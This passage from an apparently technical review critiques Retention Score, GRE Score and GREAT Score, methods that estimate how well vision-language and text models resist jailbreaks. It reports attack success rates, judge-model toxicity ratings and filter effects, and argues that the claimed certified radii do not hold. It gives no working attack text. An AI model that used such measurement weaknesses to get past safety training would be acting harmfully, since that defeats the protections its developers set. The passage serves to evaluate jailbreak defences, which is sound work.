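Li and colleagues compared the scores with robust accuracy under attack for one service, DeepFace. They used Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, with a perturbation size of 2 and 100 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 84.4% for old faces and 72.6% for young ones, and 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without. In both pairs, the group with the higher GREAT Score also had the higher robust accuracy. Across all four groups, the two rankings differ only in the order of old faces and faces without glasses. Old faces have a slightly higher score (0.979 against 0.969) but a lower robust accuracy.

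This is weak support. Without DeepFace's clean accuracy on each group, we can't tell how many of the failures the attack caused. The service may have been wrong on many of the faces with glasses before the attack. The attack also can't test the claimed guarantee. No local score can exceed 1.253, so a successful change of length 2 doesn't contradict any of them.

The audit establishes that these services were less confident, or agreed less often with FAN, on some groups of synthetic faces than on others. That helps identify which groups to examine more closely, and the auditor didn't have to upload any real person's photograph. Because the proof behind the score fails, Baidu's score of 1.048 can't be interpreted as a perturbation size that its classifier can withstand.

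### Retention Score for models that read images

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Its developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) adapts the GREAT Score to measure how well such models resist jailbreaks.

The model has no fixed list of classes, so a second program, the judge, rates each answer. It returns a probability that the answer is toxic and a probability that it isn't. The local score is

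√(π/2) · max(P(non-toxic) − P(toxic), 0).

If the judge considers an answer 90% likely to be non-toxic, the score is 1.253 · 0.8, or 1.00. If it considers the answer more likely toxic than not, the score is zero. The Retention Score is the mean over many generated inputs. It has one version for images and one for text:

| | Retention-I (images) | Retention-T (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion, producing faces | DiffuSeq, paraphrasing prompts |
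| Generated inputs | 50 faces for each of four groups | 50 paraphrases of each prompt |
| Prompts | 50 that tend to provoke toxic continuations | 20 harmful requests |
| Judge | Perspective API, a toxicity rating service | Llama-70B chat, a language model |

Li and colleagues tested three open models, all in versions with 13 billion parameters, and compared the scores with the success rates of published attacks:

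| Model | Retention-I | Image attack success | Retention-T | Text attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

In both comparisons, a higher score goes with a lower success rate. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six.

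Retention-I can also be tested within each model by comparing the four groups of faces. Groups with higher Retention-I should have lower attack success, which would give a Spearman correlation of −1. The correlation is −1 for InstructBLIP, −0.4 for MiniGPT-4 and +0.8 for LLaVA. The attack on LLaVA succeeded least often on men's faces, even though LLaVA's Retention-I was lowest for that group.

The text version has better evidence, from an experiment that Li and colleagues ran for another purpose. To see whether adding vision makes a language model easier to jailbreak, they compared each model, given an image of random noise, with the plain language model it was built on:

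| Model | Change in Retention-T | Change in text attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | −0.002 | −0.2 |
| LLaVA | −0.087 | +8.4 |
| InstructBLIP | −0.166 | +55.9 |

Adding vision made little difference to MiniGPT-4 but weakened the other two models. Subtracting these changes from the earlier results gives scores and success rates for the three plain models. Across all six systems, the order by Retention-T is the reverse of the order by attack success, except that MiniGPT-4 and its plain version, which are almost tied, swap places. The correlation is −0.94. The six systems aren't independent because they form three related pairs, but this evidence is more persuasive than results from three models alone.

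The success rates for image and text attacks are not comparable. LLaVA's 58.4% for images and 9.4% for text come from different prompts and different definitions of success. An image attack counted as successful if Perspective rated the answer toxic, and a text attack if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, explain why attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Comparisons within one column are safer because the models faced the same procedure, though an attack may still suit one model better than another.

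Li and colleagues also scored two commercial services, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, with 100 faces per group and 20 prompts. Gemini let users choose how much harmful content to block:

| Service | Retention-I |
|---|---|
| Gemini, blocking most | 1.245 |
| Gemini, blocking some | 1.238 |
| GPT-4V | 1.206 |
| Gemini, blocking few | 1.193 |
| Gemini, blocking none | 0.247 |

The paper's text places GPT-4V between the "some" and "most" settings, but by these numbers it falls between "few" and "some". When Gemini blocked a prompt, Li and colleagues recorded a toxicity of zero, which gives the maximum local score. The jump from 0.247 to 1.193 therefore probably reflects how often the filter blocked prompts. They ran no attacks on either service, so the results don't show whether the filter would have stopped a deliberate jailbreak.

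Under the same rule, a service could get a perfect score of 1.253 by blocking every prompt, including harmless ones. An evaluator should report both a model's Retention Score and how often it answers harmless questions, just as one should report clean accuracy with a certified radius.

The savings in computing time are smaller than for image classifiers. On four data-centre graphics cards, Retention-I took 33 to 106 minutes per model, while the image attack took 8 to 17 hours. Retention-T took about 25 hours and the text attack about 49, so Retention-T only halved the time.

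### GRE Score for language models

*GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) extends the approach to text-only models. A conditional text generator produces synthetic prompts, and the score is based on the margin in refusal scores instead of the toxicity margin. The evaluation covers eight language models on five dimensions, including ethics, safety and potential misuse.

Li and colleagues compare the resulting ranking with one from *TrustLLM* (2024), a benchmark that evaluated 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. They describe the two rankings as consistent and report that their method is five to eight times faster than traditional evaluation. With eight models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly high value could be due to chance.

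Agreement with *TrustLLM* also differs from agreement with attack success. The benchmark covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, and a model may do well on several of these without resisting jailbreaks. More capable models may do better on all of them, just as better image classifiers tend to have higher clean and robust accuracy. Comparing the refusal margin with a simple measure of general ability would show whether the margin adds information beyond general ability.

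Larger models did not always score higher, and all eight models did worse on robustness and privacy than in the other areas. An almost identical abstract of *GRE Score* was already on the NeurIPS site in 2024, so these findings probably describe models from that year or earlier.

A refusal margin suits harmful requests, which a model should usually refuse, but it is a poor measure for other requests. A model that refuses everything would have the largest possible margin, and a model that gives a safe, helpful answer to a borderline question might get a low score.

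### The size of a change to a text

Both scores come with a claimed certificate. For images, the claim at least has a clear meaning, since a perturbation changes pixel values and has an L2 length. A change to text has no such length, because words are not numerical values.

Li and colleagues get around this with an encoder, a network that turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and a decoder that turns such a list back into text. A perturbation is a change to the numbers, measured by its L2 length. Retention-T is supposed to be a radius in this space within which the model's answers stay non-toxic.

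The unit of length in this space is arbitrary. Suppose someone divides the encoder's outputs by ten and has the decoder multiply them by ten before it writes the text. Every prompt produces the same text, answer and score as before, but every perturbation is a tenth as long. A large enough factor makes any minimal perturbation shorter than LLaVA's score of 0.342. The score therefore can't be a lower bound in all of these spaces, and its formula doesn't identify any where it would be.

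A radius in the encoder's space would also be hard to use, because attackers work with text. The text attack in the study adds a whole passage to the request. Li and colleagues don't report how far this moves the prompt in the encoder's space, so a reader can't tell whether a radius of 0.342 would cover any real attack. They acknowledge that a certificate based on the number of changed words would be more valuable.

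The paraphrases are another weakness. Some are garbled, and at least one turns a harmful request into a factual question about computer viruses. A model can answer that question safely, which raises its score without showing that it would resist the original request.

For images, the theorem fails, as the GREAT Score theorem does, because the noise is on the latent code and the perturbation is on the image. The new theorem is also stronger, stating that the mean local score over all prompts and generated images is a safe radius for each prompt whose original answer is non-toxic. Suppose the judge gives a non-toxic probability of 1 for one prompt and 0.51 for another, whatever the generated image. The local scores are 1.253 and 0.025, with a mean of 0.639. The theorem then implies that no image change smaller than 0.639 can make the second answer toxic, although that answer is already almost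 at the threshold.

Even a valid radius of this size would offer little protection. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these models, has 150,528 pixel values. A change with an L2 length of 1.253, spread evenly over these values, alters each by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The image attack in the study could change every value by 16 steps, giving an L2 length of up to about 24.

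Adding noise to the pixels is only a partial repair here. If a service adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model answers, the judge's toxicity rating, averaged over the noise, changes at a limited rate as the image changes, so a margin in that average gives a certified radius. An image classifier can take a majority vote over many noisy copies, but a language model has to give the user one answer. The certificate would therefore guarantee only that the answer's expected toxicity stays below 50%, according to a judge that can be wrong.

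If an evaluator draws prompts at random from a defined source, the mean score is close to the model's true mean on that source, even without a certificate. With Retention-T, however, the 1,000 paraphrases come from only 20 requests, and paraphrases of one request tend to get similar answers. For 20 independent requests, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 0.38 with 95% confidence, about twice the difference between the best and worst of the three models.
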